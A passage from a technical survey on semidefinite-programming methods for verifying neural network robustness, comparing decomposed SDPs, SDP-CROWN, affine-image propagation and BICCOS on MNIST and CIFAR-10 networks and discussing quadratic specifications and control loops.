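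This replacement is also a kind of block decomposition. A symmetric matrix is scaled diagonally dominant exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices that each involve only two rows. The split doesn't use chordal graphs, so it can lose accuracy, but it works for a dense matrix.

The next table gives results from the 2026 tests, again for Euclidean perturbations. NOR and ADV mark ordinary and adversarial training. The last three networks have no Lipschitz regularisation. BICCOS is another verifier that combines cutting planes with branch-and-bound.

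| Network | Radius | Upper limit from attack | Affine-image with branch-and-bound | Affine-image alone | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 1.0 | 50.5% | 49.5% (8.4 s) | 44% (2.1 s) | 32.5% (1.9 s) | 40.5% (58 s) |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 70.5% (14 s) | 66.5% (7.7 s) | 63.5% (39 s) | 6% (140 s) |
| CNN-small NOR, MNIST | 0.15 | 98% | 86.5% (27 s) | 69% (10 s) | 42% (8.4 s) | 30.5% (112 s) |
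| CNN-small ADV, MNIST | 0.25 | 98.5% | 96.5% (7.0 s) | 90.5% (4.4 s) | 33% (7.8 s) | 3.5% (147 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv, CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 63.5% | 49% (49 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 9% (8.0 s) | 13.5% (123 s) |

These results limit how much a decomposed SDP could add, even though nobody ran one. On all nine Lipschitz-regularised networks, the affine-image method with branch-and-bound comes within 2 percentage points of the attack's upper limit. On the five other networks the gap is between 2 and 14.5 points, so tighter relaxations could still help there.

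The first row also casts doubt on an earlier figure. In the 2025 tests, the low-rank SDP reportedly verified 53% of images on this network at this radius, but the newer attack shows that at most 50.5% can be robust. If the network and images are the same, as the newer paper indicates, the low-rank method counted at least five of the 200 images as verified even though they have adversarial examples. A factorised solution that was only locally optimal could cause such an error, but neither paper explains the discrepancy.

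### Where no direct comparison exists

The published tests of LayerSDP allow every pixel to change by up to ε, while those of SDP-CROWN and its successor limit the Euclidean distance, so the percentages are not comparable even for similar networks. On CIFAR-10, a per-pixel radius of 2/255 gives a box whose corners are about 111/255 from the original image. A Euclidean radius of 32/255 doesn't reach those corners but allows much larger changes to a single pixel, so neither set contains the other. The affine-image method extends in theory to per-pixel perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues tested only the Euclidean case.

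Dathathri and colleagues used per-pixel perturbations on convolutional networks for their main results, whereas Batten and colleagues tested fully connected networks. If the relaxation were split by layer for the CIFAR-10 architecture of CNN-A-Adv, the largest block would have 7,169 rows.

Newton and Papachristodoulou's comparison with α-β-CROWN comes closest to a direct test against a leading verifier, but it used small random networks, so it provides little evidence about image classifiers.

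VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, would be a natural place to compare decomposed SDPs with other methods. Chiu and colleagues note that many of its highly ranked entrants rely on bound propagation, but they cite reports only up to 2024, which leaves open whether any leading entrant in 2025 or 2026 solved a decomposed SDP. Speed would be a serious obstacle for such an entrant. Chiu and colleagues gave each branch-and-bound verifier 300 seconds per image in 2025. LayerSDP averaged less than that on only two of the seven networks for which Batten and colleagues reported its times, although on different hardware.

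### Where decomposition has the advantage

The split works best on deep, narrow networks, because the blocks stay small while one program still relates all the layers. Bound propagation, by contrast, passes only a linear function from layer to layer, so the errors can accumulate. The main problem for the split is still that the feasible set's interior shrinks in deep ReLU programs.

Quadratic specifications are another good case. SDP-CROWN bounds a linear function of the output, such as the lead of one class over another. To bound the length of the output vector, a linear method can bound the output in many directions and combine the results. In two dimensions, 23 evenly spaced directions overestimate the length by at most 1%, but the number needed grows exponentially with the output dimension. DeepSDP bounds the length with a single program, because the squared length is quadratic in the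 output.

SDP methods in general have this advantage, including the gradient method. Dathathri and colleagues verified a quadratic stability property of a decoder, a network that generates images from a short code. Their bounds closely matched the worst violations that attacks found. Gradient steps suit a decoder better than blocks do because its output layer is wide.

Control loops combine both features, because simulating a controlled system means applying the same small network repeatedly, which amounts to one very deep and narrow network. At 30 time steps, the Cart40 system has 120 hidden layers of 40 neurons. The undivided DeepSDP matrix then has 4,805 rows, while the blocks of the chain split still have at most 81.

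The properties of interest in control are often quadratic too. A common way to prove stability is to show that some quadratic measure of the state shrinks, as in

x_TᵀQx_T ≤ x₀ᵀQx₀,

where x₀ and x_T are the first and last states. This inequality has no product of x₀ and x_T, so the chain split loses nothing. Xue and colleagues' cart-pole tests support this use, but they compare the split only with DeepSDP. The experiments on SDP-CROWN and affine-image propagation cover only image classifiers, so how these methods would perform on a control loop remains unknown.
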